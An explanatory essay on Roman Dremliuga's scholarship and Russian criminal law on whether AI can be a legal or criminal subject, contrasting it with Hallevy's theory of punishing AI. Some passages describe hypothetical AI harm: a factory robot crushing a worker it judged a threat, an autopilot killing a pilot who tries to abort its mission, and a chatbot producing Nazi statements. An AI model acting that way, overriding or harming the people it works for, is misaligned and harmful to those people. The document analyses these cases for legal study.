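# Roman Dremliuga on whether an AI system can be a subject of crime under Russian criminal law

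## What Russian criminal law requires of an offender

Only a human being can commit a crime under Russian law. Roman Dremliuga, a legal scholar at the Far Eastern Federal University (FEFU) in Vladivostok, has written since 2018 on the legal status of artificial intelligence (AI) and on crimes that people commit with it. His main answer on status is in *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law*, where Dremliuga, Mamychev and colleagues (2019) concluded that a state could formally make an AI system a subject of law, meaning anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. They added that people have no moral duty to do so, because AI systems have little in common with humans. The conditions are stricter for a subject of crime, the Russian term for a person who can commit a crime and be held responsible for it.

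Dremliuga holds the degree of candidate of legal sciences, the Russian research degree closest to a PhD. He was deputy director for development of FEFU's School of Law in November 2017, when FEFU (2017) announced that he would join an international study of AI and trust in technology under Google and the Association of Pacific Rim Universities. By 2021 he also headed a master's programme in AI and big data at the university's mathematics and computing institute.

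The first of his relevant papers, *Artificial Intelligence as a Social Regulator* (2018, with Koshel), is about software that monitors and steers people's behaviour. Two joint papers from 2019 deal with legal status. One, written with Alexey Mamychev, O. A. Dremliuga and Yulia Matyuk, contains the answer given above. The other is *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person*. *The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems* (2020), also a joint paper, concerns the guilt of people who build AI or use it to commit crimes. In 2021 Dremliuga wrote *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Purposes* alone and, with Alexander Korobeev, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Gather and Analyse Evidence*, which is about AI in police work.

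### The four elements of a crime

The rules on offenders are in the General Part of the Criminal Code of the Russian Federation (1996). Under Article 8, in the English translation that the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO hosts, the ground for criminal liability is "the commission of a deed containing all the elements of a crime". Russian doctrine counts four:

- The object is what the offence attacks. Russian lawyers describe it as a protected social relation, such as property or road safety.
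- The objective side is the outward event: the act or failure to act and, where the offence requires them, the harm and the causal link between the two.
- The subject is the offender, who must have certain legal characteristics.
- The subjective side is what went on in the offender's mind, above all guilt.

A crime under Russian criminal law has four elements, and if any is missing there is no crime, however serious the harm. Suppose a motorist speeds through a crossing and kills a pedestrian. The object is road safety and human life, the objective side is the speeding and the death it caused, the subject is the motorist, and the subjective side is the motorist's attitude to the risk.

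An AI system can complete the objective, or outward, side of some offences. Mosechkin (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Liability*, searched the Code for such offences and found them easily. In one of his examples, a factory robot classified a worker as a threat to its task and crushed him against neighbouring equipment with a hydraulic arm. In another, a Microsoft chatbot began producing statements such as "Hitler was right" after a short time among internet users. Mosechkin thought that such statements, if made by a person, could show the signs of two offences, the rehabilitation of Nazism (Article 354.1) and incitement to hatred (Article 282). He expected the list of offences to grow. He found the subjective side immeasurably harder to apply to machines, and the Code sets another condition that comes before it.

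### A natural person, of age and sane

Under Article 19, only a sane natural person who has reached the age set by the Code can be held criminally responsible.

Lawyers disagree about how this article relates to Article 8, because the Code calls the requirements in this article the "general conditions" of responsibility and those in Article 8 its "ground". Trapaidze (2021), in a paper on whether the offender's age is a condition or a ground of responsibility, concluded that the two concepts are identical. On either view, a defendant who does not meet one of the three conditions has committed no crime.

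A "natural person" is a human being, so the term excludes companies, animals and machines, whatever their abilities. Even an AI system shown to reason as well as an adult would fall outside Article 19 unless the legislature changed the law. In *Perpetrator of a crime*, Kufleva (2024) describes the human-only rule as still in force, based on the Code as amended to 6 April 2024.

Article 20 sets the general age of criminal responsibility at 16, and at 14 for a list of offences that includes murder and the intentional infliction of grave injury. The legislature has changed that list over the years, including in July 2004, according to the translation in the University of Nottingham's *Age of criminal responsibility*. Age serves as a proxy for maturity, so Article 20 makes an exception for some teenagers who are old enough. A teenager is not criminally responsible if his development lags so far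 behind, for reasons other than mental disorder, that he could not fully understand or control what he was doing. Age is an awkward condition to apply to software because a program's years in operation do not indicate its maturity.

Writers on AI care most about the condition of sanity (*vmenyaemost*). The Code defines only insanity. Under Article 21, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Incapacity*, a person is insane if, at the time of the act, he "was unable to understand the actual character or social danger of his actions", or was unable to govern them, because of a chronic or temporary mental disorder, mental deficiency or another such condition. Doctrine defines sanity as the opposite, the capacity to understand one's actions and their danger to society (the intellectual part) and to control them (the volitional part).

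Will, the capacity to direct one's own conduct, enters Russian criminal law through the volitional part of sanity. Article 21 joins the lack of understanding and the lack of will with "or", so someone whose illness leaves him unable to stop himself from setting fire to an inhabited house is insane even if he fully understands what he is doing. Even a successful argument that an AI system "understands" its actions would therefore establish only one of the two parts of sanity.

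A further difficulty, which debates about machine sanity tend to overlook, is that Article 21 has a medical criterion as well as a psychological one. A system with no mind to fall ill is not insane under the article, but that is no reason to call it sane. The Code assumes a human being with ordinary faculties and treats insanity as the loss of those faculties through illness.

A court does not punish an insane person who kills, but it can order compulsory medical treatment. Such measures remain in active use, and the Supreme Court most recently amended its 2011 guidance on them, *On the practice of applying compulsory medical measures*, in December 2025 and May 2026. The state can therefore act against a source of danger without finding anyone guilty. Kufleva writes that hardly anyone in history has disputed that the state may also take measures against things that are not persons, and that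 the dispute is over whether those measures are criminal punishment.

### Guilt

Guilt (*vina*, also translated as "culpability") is the offender's mental attitude to the act and its results. Under Article 5, a person is criminally liable only for acts and consequences for which a court has established guilt. The article also rules out "objective imputation", which is criminal liability for harm caused innocently. Article 24 recognises two forms of guilt, intent and negligence, and makes purely negligent conduct a crime only where the article on that offence provides for it. Article 25 divides intent into two types, and Article 26 does the same for negligence.

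| Kind of guilt | What the offender knows or foresees | Attitude to the harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Knows the act is dangerous to society; foresees that harm is possible or inevitable | Wants it |
| Indirect intent | Knows the act is dangerous to society; foresees that harm is possible | Does not want it, but consciously allows it or is indifferent to it |
| Recklessness | Foresees that harm is possible | Counts on preventing it, without sufficient grounds |
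| Carelessness | Does not foresee harm, though with due attention he should and could have | None, because he never considered it |

The Russian category of recklessness (*legkomyslie*) is narrower than the English word suggests. A person who sees a risk and does not care about it is reckless in English usage, but under Article 25 that indifference counts as indirect intent.

Sanity and intent both involve will, but sanity requires that a person could control his conduct, while intent requires that he wanted or accepted a result such as a death. A machine might have something like that capacity for control without anything like wanting, so showing the first does not establish the second. *The Concept of Culpability in Criminal Law and AI Systems* attributes to an AI system, "in some sense", its own designed cognition and will. That passage concerns the guilt of a human who uses the system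 and does not propose the system as a defendant.

Mosechkin compared the behavior of machines with the four kinds of guilt. He likened the factory robot to carelessness, along with a diagnostic system that wrongly found influenza in an infant who then died of a bacterial infection, because neither system foresaw the harm. He likened a driverless car that breaks the speed limit on its own and causes damage to recklessness. For intent he turned to hostile military systems, whose instructions are to harm the enemy. However, he wrote that the guilt of an AI only remotely resembles the intellectual and volitional elements of human activity.

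Even that depends on reading "foresee" and "want" loosely. A car's software may calculate the probability of a collision, but Article 26 concerns a person who understands that others may be harmed and unreasonably relies on luck or skill. Mosechkin also suggested that a machine's guilt might in some respects be easier to establish than a human's, because people wrote its algorithm and its behaviour follows fairly strict rules. Dremliuga and Korobeev reject this description of the technology, pointing out that developers train most current systems instead of programming them and can predict their behaviour only with some degree of probability. If they are right, a court could not determine a system's "attitude" simply by reading its code.

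Article 28 covers harm caused without intent or negligence. A person is not guilty if he did not realise, and in the circumstances could not have realised, that his act was dangerous. He is also not guilty if he did not foresee the harm and either had no duty to foresee it or could not have done so. The same applies if he foresaw the harm but could not prevent it because extreme conditions or nervous strain exceeded his psychophysiological capacities.

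This article matters most for AI in a case Mosechkin constructed. A self-learning car misjudges a situation and hits a pedestrian, although the user followed every instruction and the manufacturer and developer made no mistakes. If any of the humans involved caused the harm, they did so without guilt. Mosechkin saw signs of a traffic offence under Article 264 in the car's own activity. But the car is not a natural person, so under the present Code no one has committed a crime. Much of the pressure to make AI a subject of crime comes from cases like this one, although the outcome is already the same under Russian law whenever a blameless human causes an accident.

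### Why a company cannot be an offender

Dremliuga and his 2019 co-authors note that legal entities (organisations, such as companies, that the law treats as persons) are not subjects of criminal law in Russia, and they list Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, China, Denmark, France, Israel and the United States among the countries that do hold them criminally liable. Russia therefore lacks the obvious precedent for punishing something that is not human. The Israeli scholar Gabriel Hallevy relies on the company analogy in his case for punishing AI, but the analogy is much weaker in a country that does not convict companies.

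The wording of Article 19 excludes companies from criminal liability, and it reflects the idea that guilt is a state of an individual mind. A company has no age in the relevant sense and no psyche that could be healthy or ill. Its supposed intentions are those of its managers, whom a prosecutor can charge individually. Legal systems that convict companies attribute the conduct and state of mind of certain people to the organisation. Russia instead fines companies under a separate Code of Administrative Offences.

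The argument over whether only humans can be offenders is much older than AI. Kufleva quotes the nineteenth-century Russian jurist Nikolai Tagantsev, who accepted that the state might fine or dissolve a corporation but classed such measures as civil, administrative or political. The German jurist Franz von Liszt disagreed and held that once the law recognises that corporations can act, punishing them is both possible and expedient. By the middle of the twentieth century Soviet lawyers treated the human-only rule as beyond dispute, and one of them, V. S. Orlov, derived it from the nature of the socialist order. The rule remained after that order ended. While the present Code was being drafted, A. V. Naumov argued for corporate criminal liability and N. F. Kuznetsova against it, and the Code was adopted without it. Supporters still say corporate liability would improve prevention and compensation.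 Kufleva objects on moral grounds, arguing that criminal law condemns people for their choices and should not apply to anything incapable of a free moral choice.

### Subject of law, subject of crime, tool of crime

Russian law can answer separately whether an AI system can be a subject of law, whether it can be a subject of crime, and whether it is a tool of crime. Much of the writing on AI and crime merges these questions.

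Not every subject of law can commit a crime under Russian law. A company can own property and sue its debtors, and a newborn child can inherit a flat, but neither can be a criminal offender. If the Russian legislature gave AI systems some form of legal personality, prosecutors still could not charge one unless the legislature also rewrote Article 19 and decided what age, sanity and guilt mean for a machine. Kufleva thinks these changes would destroy the doctrine of the elements of a crime, because non-human offenders would need a parallel doctrine of their own. Mosechkin denies that AI is an independent subject of crime now, but accepts that it could become one if the law recognised it as a person.

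Some Russian writers seek a middle position by separating the subject of crime from the subject of criminal liability, so that one party commits the offence and another bears the consequences. Kufleva finds this separation theoretically doubtful. Writers also still dispute whether an AI system can be a subject of law at all. In *Autonomy of the Person and Autonomy of AI Systems*, Uvarkin (2026) set out to explain why systems of algorithmic computation will not become subjects of law.

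Russian lawyers usually classify AI as a tool of crime, meaning a thing that a human offender uses to commit a crime. Antonova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, concluded that AI systems are at present only tools or means, and that the subjects are the natural persons who design, produce or use them to commit a dangerous act. In one of her examples, a British energy company sent almost £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account after a fraudster imitated its chief executive with synthetic audio. All four elements are easy to identify in that case. The fraudster is the subject, the intent is his, and the voice software has the same legal role as a forged signature. The classification fits less well when nobody intended harm and the system itself chose the harmful action. Dremliuga and Korobeev describe autonomy as the point at which an AI system becomes, at least in practice, the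 centre of decision-making, and such a system is unlike an ordinary tool.

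## Whether AI can be a subject of law at all, 2018–2019

Dremliuga first wrote about AI as a means of governing people, and mentioned only in passing that it might have rights of its own. In 2018 Dremliuga and Koshel defined a regulating algorithm as program code that automatically controls or influences human behaviour. Such code can set rules, monitor behaviour, and detect and punish violations. A website that refuses weak passwords applies a rule its operator wrote in advance, while a bank's fraud-detection program learns customers' spending patterns and can block a payment by itself. Dremliuga and Koshel thought states should adopt these systems because they considered them cheaper and usually more objective than officials. They also urged great caution, because the software can infer private facts such as sexual orientation from public ones, it can pick up the prejudices of the people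 whose decisions it learns from, and it has flaws that hackers can exploit.

They noted, without discussing it further, that some scholars expected AI systems to become new subjects of law. Dremliuga took up the question in 2019.

### The "missing something" objection

Opponents of legal status for AI, as Dremliuga and colleagues describe them in *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law*, hold that a machine lacks some quality that a subject of law must have, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or the ability to intend. The name and structure of this objection come from the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, set it out in three steps:

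1. Some quality X is essential to being a person.
2. No AI could possess X.
3. A computer that behaves as though it had X only simulates X, and a simulation of a thing is not the thing itself.

Solum examined this objection but did not accept it. The 2019 paper quotes his third step while summarising the opponents' case, so a reader could easily take him for one of them. He rejected the version about souls because courts in a society with many religions should not base their decisions on theology. He wrote that he did not know whether a machine could be conscious. But if consciousness results from brain processes, and a computer can model those processes, then perhaps a computer can reproduce consciousness too. He thought philosophers who rule this out claim to know more about the mind than anyone does.

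Solum also drew a distinction that is missing from the 2019 paper. He imagined one AI that applies to serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else, and another that invokes the US constitutional ban on slavery to argue that nobody may own it. In the trustee case, a court need only ask whether the AI can do the job, not whether it has an inner life. Consciousness matters a great deal in the slavery case, because the right exists for its holder's sake, and a machine that cannot experience its life as good or bad seems not to need it. The "missing something" objection therefore has force against some kinds of legal status but very little against others. Dremliuga and colleagues ask about legal capacity in general, which makes the objection look more important than it is for tasks such as signing contracts or managing property.

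### Companies, animals and children

Supporters of legal status for AI usually argue by analogy. Companies, children and legally incapable people have rights and duties, although most legal systems restrict those rights and duties. Animals generally have neither, with rare exceptions such as Cecilia, a chimpanzee whom an Argentine judge recognised as a subject of law in 2016 (the 2019 paper calls her Cecil).

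Each analogy supports a different part of the case. A newborn child can be a subject of law without understanding anything, because a guardian acts for it, but the law protects the child because it is human. A company is not human, but there are humans behind it. Solum found that the company analogy did not support the case for AI, because a company may be merely a placeholder for the rights of natural persons. If the state seizes a company's property, the shareholders bear the loss. An AI system that held property for its own sake would have no one behind it to bear such a loss.

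Dremliuga and colleagues nevertheless rely on the example of companies in their summary, where they write that the legal structures for recognising AI already exist. This is right as a point about legal technique, but it gives legislatures no reason to use those structures for AI.

The chimpanzee is in some ways the closest comparison to AI, since it is neither human nor a group of humans. Advocates for chimpanzees cite qualities the animals share with people, such as intelligence and autonomy. Wojtczak (2021), in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, objected that arguing from animals or companies to AI assumes a single ranking of entities by their similarity to humans. She also called it a myth that sentience and reason are the criteria for legal subjectivity. Existing law supports her view, because a company resembles a human much less than a chimpanzee does but has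 far more rights.

### A legislature's freedom to decide

The central claim of the 2019 paper is that a legal system may recognise anything as a subject of law. Some legal systems have recognised idols and geographical features. For the theory behind this, Dremliuga and colleagues quote Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), who argued in *Of, for, and by the people* that legal personality is a kind of useful pretence. A legal system treats something as a person because doing so serves the system's purposes, whether or not it really is one.

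The 2019 paper adds that a declaration alone is not enough, but does not specify what else a legislature must do. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant discuss this using the example of Ecuador, whose constitution gives rights to nature. Because nature cannot go to court, the constitution also lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used that power to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. A legislature that recognised AI systems would likewise have to decide which rights and duties they had, who could represent them, and how anyone could collect money from them.

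Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that this could work and argued against AI personhood. They mainly feared that people would use robots to avoid liability. They compared this to the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the House of Lords found no legal basis for making the member states pay instead. They thought a robot with no owner or controller would be worse, because its victims would have no one to pursue once its account was empty. They concluded that the law should ensure purely synthetic entities never become persons.

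Dremliuga concludes that the law can recognize AI as a subject but that nobody is obliged to do so. Both points already appear in the earlier article. He and his co-authors leave out its third point, that states should not grant recognition, and they neither answer the argument about liability nor take a position on whether recognition would be wise.

Other scholars reject the starting point. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, denied that idols and bodies of water are legal persons, whatever a legislature or court declares. In his view, only something of ultimate value, which matters for its own sake, can hold claim-rights, which correspond to duties others owe the holder. He included some human groups because they are shared projects of human beings. Part of this dispute is about words, since Kurki would agree that a parliament can pass a statute calling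 a river a person. But if he is right, a legislature cannot settle the formal question separately from the moral one, at least for claim-rights.

The only AI example in the 2019 paper is Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen. Citing an article in *Forbes*, Dremliuga and colleagues write that at least one intelligent system has thus formally become a subject of law. This is weak evidence, because the announcement did not specify what the robot could own, whether it could sue, or who would answer for damage it caused. Without any identifiable rights or duties, Sophia does not meet the ordinary definition of a subject of law. The episode mainly shows that a government was willing to use the word "citizen" for publicity.

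### The argument from morality

Even if the law sets no limit, morality might give a legislature a reason to act. Dremliuga and colleagues argue that law and morality are both means of social control, and that people tend to break laws they consider immoral. Their example is the underground copying of banned books in Soviet countries from the mid-1960s, which readers continued even though it was a crime. On this reasoning, a legislature should consider moral standards, including any moral duty to recognise AI.

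They find no such duty at present. In their view, moral rules come from human needs, fears and limitations. It is wrong to "turn off" a person because nobody can turn that person on again, and a machine with a power switch does not raise the same problem. They regard even environmental ethics and animal rights as resting on human interests. Campaigns to recognize new subjects of law mostly depend on similarity to existing ones, and present AI systems have too little in common with people to qualify. One writer they quote compared excluding sociable robots to denying people rights because of race, religion or gender. They think this comparison may be too emotional.

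The argument moves too quickly from where morality comes from to whom it protects. Rules that grew out of human needs can still protect creatures that do not share those needs, as bans on cruelty to animals do. The argument also lacks a standard for which similarities count and how many would be enough. The example of switching off a system is weak too, because an operator who deletes the only copy cannot turn it on again. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant reached the same conclusion about duty with a more defensible argument, that current robots do not consistently pass any plausible test of moral standing and that people can choose not to build ones that would.

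Dremliuga and colleagues accept that the answer could change, and they quote Solum in support. Solum wrote that people would have very good reason to treat AI systems as persons if the systems behaved in the right way and cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind the behaviour were relatively similar to those of the human mind. He added that people "might be forced to refine our concept of person". In the 2019 paper, "might" became "will", perhaps because the passage was translated into Russian and back. The AI systems of 2026 come much closer to meeting the behavioural condition than those of 2019 did, but cognitive science has not confirmed that their processes are relatively similar to those of the human mind.

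### Criteria for recognising a new legal person

Three days before a journal accepted that paper, another journal published *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person*, which Dremliuga wrote with Pavel Kuznetcov and Mamychev. They advised legislators to consider how society will react to a new legal person, how the change will affect the legal system, and why it is necessary. In considering the effect on the legal system, they put the rights of existing subjects first, above all the fundamental rights and freedoms of human beings. They observed that the unusual legal persons recognised so far meet all three criteria: society accepts them, their effects on the legal system are manageable, and they bring a definite benefit.

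This seems to contradict the claim in *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law* that there are no objective criteria for recognition. The two papers are compatible if they answer different questions. The claim is about validity, meaning that a statute can make a thing a subject of law whatever its qualities. The list is meant to help a legislature decide whether passing such a statute would be good policy.

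Some of the wording in *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person* does not fit this reading, since it says every legal person "has to be recognized as such by society". If that is a condition of validity, legislatures are not free to recognise whatever they like, and Sophia becomes a problem for Dremliuga. Feminist scholars, among others, objected that the robot had received more rights than many Saudi women, and the legal benefit of its citizenship is hard to identify. Either Sophia is not a legal person, and the other paper's example fails, or it is one, and legal persons do not need the acceptance that *Criteria* requires.

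The three criteria leave out everything about the machine itself, including consciousness, intention and similarity to humans, which decide the moral argument. The criteria are close to the test proposed by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who considered whether granting each right or duty would serve the purposes of the legal system, and preferred human beings where equally weighty moral rights conflict. Applying this test, they opposed recognising AI as a subject of law. Dremliuga, Kuznetcov and Mamychev were more open to recognition, with one firm exclusion and one case they favoured.

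They exclude military AI. They found both the European Union and the United States strongly opposed to personhood for intelligent weapons, and left liability for the damage with military officers. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) likewise places legal obligations on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon. Dremliuga and colleagues discuss this passage and reply that it is only an official interpretation, which could develop over time. However, they misquote it as allowing that a weapon might make "legally significant decisions". The original wording is "factual determinations", such as whether to fire. The error affects their argument because the manual keeps that distinction so that the legal judgement stays with a human.

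The *Criteria* paper offers two options for civilian AI systems, which could be legal persons or act as agents in business dealings between legal persons. Pagallo (2018) had warned that scholars and policymakers often confuse the two. He thought legislators should seriously consider new forms of legal agency for AI in contracts and business law, but should discard full personhood for the foreseeable future. For example, an AI agent could conclude a sale for a company without owning anything itself.

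Dremliuga, Kuznetcov and Mamychev favoured personhood for robots that look and behave like people. They considered it a good way to reduce illegal and immoral acts involving such robots, because it would discourage people from mistreating something so similar to a human. The argument does not depend on the robot having feelings. Solum had set aside arguments of this type as the easy ones, since benefits to humans could justify giving an AI almost any right. But personhood goes much further than this purpose requires. A legislature could simply forbid the abuse of humanoid robots, just as animal cruelty laws protect dogs without making them persons. The proposal also bases legal status on appearance, so it would exclude a far more capable system that had no body.

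### The European "electronic person"

Dremliuga and colleagues quoted a draft report by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee as their main evidence of political interest. The committee asked whether autonomous robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether the law needed a new category. Dremliuga and colleagues acknowledged that the report was not binding, but called it an unequivocal sign that the question was on the EU's political agenda.

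By 2019 that draft was out of date. When Parliament adopted the final resolution in February 2017, it removed the list of categories and a statement that the legal status of robots was becoming increasingly urgent. It kept a request that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, consider several solutions, including making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

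The Commission never proposed such a law. In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea, and in November 2019 the Commission's own expert group on liability found it unnecessary, because existing persons or bodies could be held responsible for the harm. Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when its resolution on civil liability for AI said that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

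According to the 2017 resolution, the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be considered simple tools. Russian supporters of AI personhood often make the same argument. Uvarkin questions it by distinguishing *avtonomiya*, the autonomy of a person, from *avtonomnost*, the autonomy of an AI system. A machine that runs without supervision has *avtonomnost*, but that alone does not make it a person who can set its own ends.

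EU legislation has since placed the duties on people and companies. The AI Act of 2024 regulates those who develop, supply and use AI systems. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product for which its manufacturer can be liable, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to sue the providers and users of AI systems. That proposal did not include electronic persons either.

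## Hallevy's case for punishing AI and Dremliuga's answer, 2019

Dremliuga and colleagues describe the dispute over AI's legal status as more combative in criminal law than elsewhere. Criminal law deals with the most serious breaches of social norms, and the state must act whatever the offender and the victim want. They call Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel, the main proponent of criminal liability for AI. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Hallevy proposed three models for deciding who is responsible when a crime involves an AI system. The paper later appeared in Turkish, with his approval, as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). He also extended the theory in two books, *When Robots Kill* (2013), on robots and homicide, and *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015),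 on all advanced AI systems and all offences.

The 2010 paper opens with the death of a 37-year-old worker at a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981, apparently the source of Mosechkin's factory robot. Hallevy writes that the robot judged the man to be a threat. This is doubtful, because industrial robots of that period generally repeated fixed movements and could not make such judgements. His legal question does not depend on this claim, since later systems do select their own actions.

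### The three models

Hallevy calls his first model perpetration via another. A human uses the AI system as an innocent agent, much as an adult might send a small child to steal. In one of his examples, a programmer designs a robot to set fire to a factory at night. In another, the owner of a household robot orders it to attack anyone who enters. The robot carries out the act, but the law attributes it to the human, who has the criminal intent. The machine has the same legal role as a burglar's screwdriver or a dog that attacks on command. This model is close to the Russian idea of a tool of crime and does not require AI to be a subject of crime.

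The natural-probable-consequence model covers crimes that the human did not plan but should have foreseen. Hallevy imagines an autopilot programmed to protect a flight's mission. When the pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, the software treats this as a threat to the mission and kills him, perhaps by cutting off his air supply. A programmer who negligently failed to prevent this would be guilty of negligent killing, if the legal system has such an offence.

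Hallevy is much harsher on a programmer who already had a criminal plan. If someone builds a robot to rob a bank and it unexpectedly kills a person who resists, Hallevy would convict the builder of the killing as though he had intended it. Russian law does not allow this. Under Article 36 of the Criminal Code, accomplices are not responsible for a crime that went beyond their intent, and under Article 5, liability depends on the defendant's own guilt. A Russian court could convict the builder of the robbery, but to hold him liable for the death it would have to establish that he intended it or was negligent.

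Under direct liability, the AI system itself is the offender. Hallevy applies this model when a system commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience and is more than an innocent agent. The system is liable in addition to any guilty human. No human has to be involved, so an AI system that programs another to commit a crime could also be liable.

The model matters most when the humans are blameless, because the AI system is then the only possible defendant. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at Florence and Maastricht, Giannini points out that the natural-probable-consequence model does not cover a programmer who neither intended a crime nor was negligent, and that any criminal response to her would be inappropriate.

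### How Hallevy finds an act and a guilty mind

Hallevy argues that criminal liability requires only an outward act and the offence's mental element. A spider that bites someone lacks the mental element, and a parrot that repeats an insult lacks the one required for defamation. He argues that any entity with both elements is liable, whether it is a human, a company or a machine. He treats childhood and insanity as exceptions, whereas Russian law makes age and sanity part of the definition of an offender.

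Hallevy argues that an AI system can easily meet the act requirement. If it moves a hydraulic arm and hits a bystander, it has performed the outward part of an assault. An omission is simpler still, because the system only has to fail to do something it had a duty to do. Giannini explains that his 2015 book drops the traditional requirement that a criminal act be a willed bodily movement, and she notes that this is far from the dominant view in Western criminal law. Without that requirement, even very simple machines can perform criminal acts, so only the mental element separates offenders from ordinary equipment.

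Hallevy defines knowledge as receiving facts through the senses and understanding them. In a machine, cameras and microphones receive the facts and a processor analyses them, which he thinks is not very different from what a brain does. The book compares a robot guard with a human guard, who may fall asleep. Both detect a movement, ask who is there and check the answer against memory.

Under the 2010 paper's test, a system has specific intent if it has a purpose, whether its own or one people programmed into it, and acts to achieve it. Courts already presume that a human defendant who acts knowingly and foresees a result as highly probable intended that result, and the 2015 book extends this presumption to AI. A chess program can calculate that a move will very probably win and then play it. By the same reasoning, a system that calculates that its action will very probably kill someone, and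 goes ahead, is presumed to have intended the death.

The weakest step in the theory is inferring a machine's intention from what it foresaw. Courts make this inference about humans because they already know that humans have intentions, and the presumption only helps to prove which one a defendant had. Whether a machine has intentions in the relevant sense is still disputed, and the presumption cannot settle that because it assumes that the machine has them.

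Hallevy considers an AI system negligent if it was unaware of a fact that it was generally capable of being aware of, and that a reasonable person could and should have been aware of. His example, like one of Mosechkin's, is a diagnostic system whose mistake leads to a patient's death. He accepts that some offences, such as hate crimes, require an emotion, and that a system without that emotion cannot commit them.

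Hallevy deals with the exceptions for children and mentally ill people by looking at why the law makes them. The law spares children partly to protect them from the harm of criminal proceedings and partly because they may not understand that their conduct is wrong. Hallevy answers that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. But an access-control program also separates permitted actions from forbidden ones, and nobody would say that it understands why theft is wrong. Hallevy also raises the possibility of an insanity defence for a malfunctioning system, and compares a computer virus to intoxication.

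### Companies and punishments

Hallevy's 2010 paper relies heavily on the history of companies' criminal liability. For centuries European law followed the Roman maxim that a company cannot commit a crime. In 1635 an English court held a company criminally liable, and lawyers gradually found ways for an entity with no body or soul to meet the requirements of an act and a guilty mind. Hallevy considers this a success and sees "no substantive legal difference" between punishing companies and punishing AI. He thinks it would be outrageous to leave AI systems outside the law as companies once were.

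The legal scholar Ying Hu, who favours criminal liability for some robots, objects that Hallevy appears to assume this extension needs little justification. As Giannini reports, Hu also criticises him for not describing in detail which robots should be liable or explaining why criminal law is the right instrument. The objection is a good one, because a court that convicts a company can usually point to people who acted and decided on its behalf. Direct liability is meant to apply even when no human had a guilty mind, so the legal technique that made companies punishable cannot be used in such cases.

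For each punishment, Hallevy then considers what it means for a human, how it would affect an AI system, and what practical measure would have the same meaning.

| Punishment | Meaning for a human | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Loss of life | Deleting the software that controls the system |
| Imprisonment | Loss of liberty | Taking the system out of use for a fixed period |
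| Suspended sentence | Threat of prison after a further offence | An entry in the criminal records, provided that the state can identify the system exactly |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the public | The same |
| Fine | Loss of property | Payment if the system has money of its own, otherwise work for the public |

The comparison between imprisonment and shutdown is not convincing, because software that is not running does not experience the loss of time as a prisoner does. The loss falls on the owner, who may be innocent. A factory, for example, would lose a year of work from a robot shut down for a year. The operator could also start an identical copy the next morning, unless the sentence covers every copy, including those owned by people unconnected to the offence.

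In the 2015 book, Hallevy accepts that retribution and deterrence would be useless against machines, although they may still matter for the humans involved. According to Giannini, he keeps two aims of punishment for the AI system: rehabilitation, which means improving its decisions through further machine learning, and incapacitation, for systems that cannot improve. Neither aim requires a conviction, because a developer can retrain a dangerous system and a regulator can ban it without anyone deciding whether it was guilty. A Russian court can likewise order compulsory treatment for an insane person who has killed, without convicting them.

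### Other critics, and Hallevy's reply

Some critics think the theory can be made coherent but should not become law. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) built their own theoretical case for punishing AI from company liability and offences that need no guilty mind. They thought punishment could deter crime in general and express society's condemnation, but concluded that it was not justified because it might have significant drawbacks and would certainly require radical legal changes. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

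Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, called direct liability at least premature, even for countries that punish companies. One of her reasons, that AI systems can perform only one or a few specific tasks, is now outdated. Her main objection is that they lack self-awareness and any meaningful purpose of their own, and therefore the capacity for judgement and free will on which blame depends. This objection still applies to systems with wider abilities, because a system can write software, plan a journey and pay bills while people still set its purposes.

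Hallevy comes closest to a reply in the preface to the 2015 book, where he mentions dozens of comments on his earlier work but names no critic. He concedes that perhaps no criminal liability should fall on technological systems, "at least yet". But he considers such liability, which he calls an "odd consequence", inevitable unless legislatures change the basic definitions of criminal law. In 2024 he published the three models again, still presenting them as solutions within the current definitions.

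Hallevy replies that existing law already leads to liability for AI, so anyone who objects must change the law. This argument has some force in a legal system that defines offenders broadly enough to include companies. It fails in Russia, where Article 19 limits criminal responsibility to natural persons. Because this definition excludes AI, Hallevy's side would need to amend the law.

### What Dremliuga and his co-authors make of the theory

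Dremliuga and colleagues summarise Hallevy in two paragraphs. They report his analogy with companies, his view that AI can meet all the basic requirements for criminal prosecution, and his system of punishments. They add that he "even suggests" imprisonment for software and hardware. They do not discuss his three models or his definitions of knowledge and intent. Their text refers to his 2015 book, but their footnote cites his 2010 article, which also contains the passage on imprisonment. This matters a little because Giannini finds the book more moderate than the article in places.

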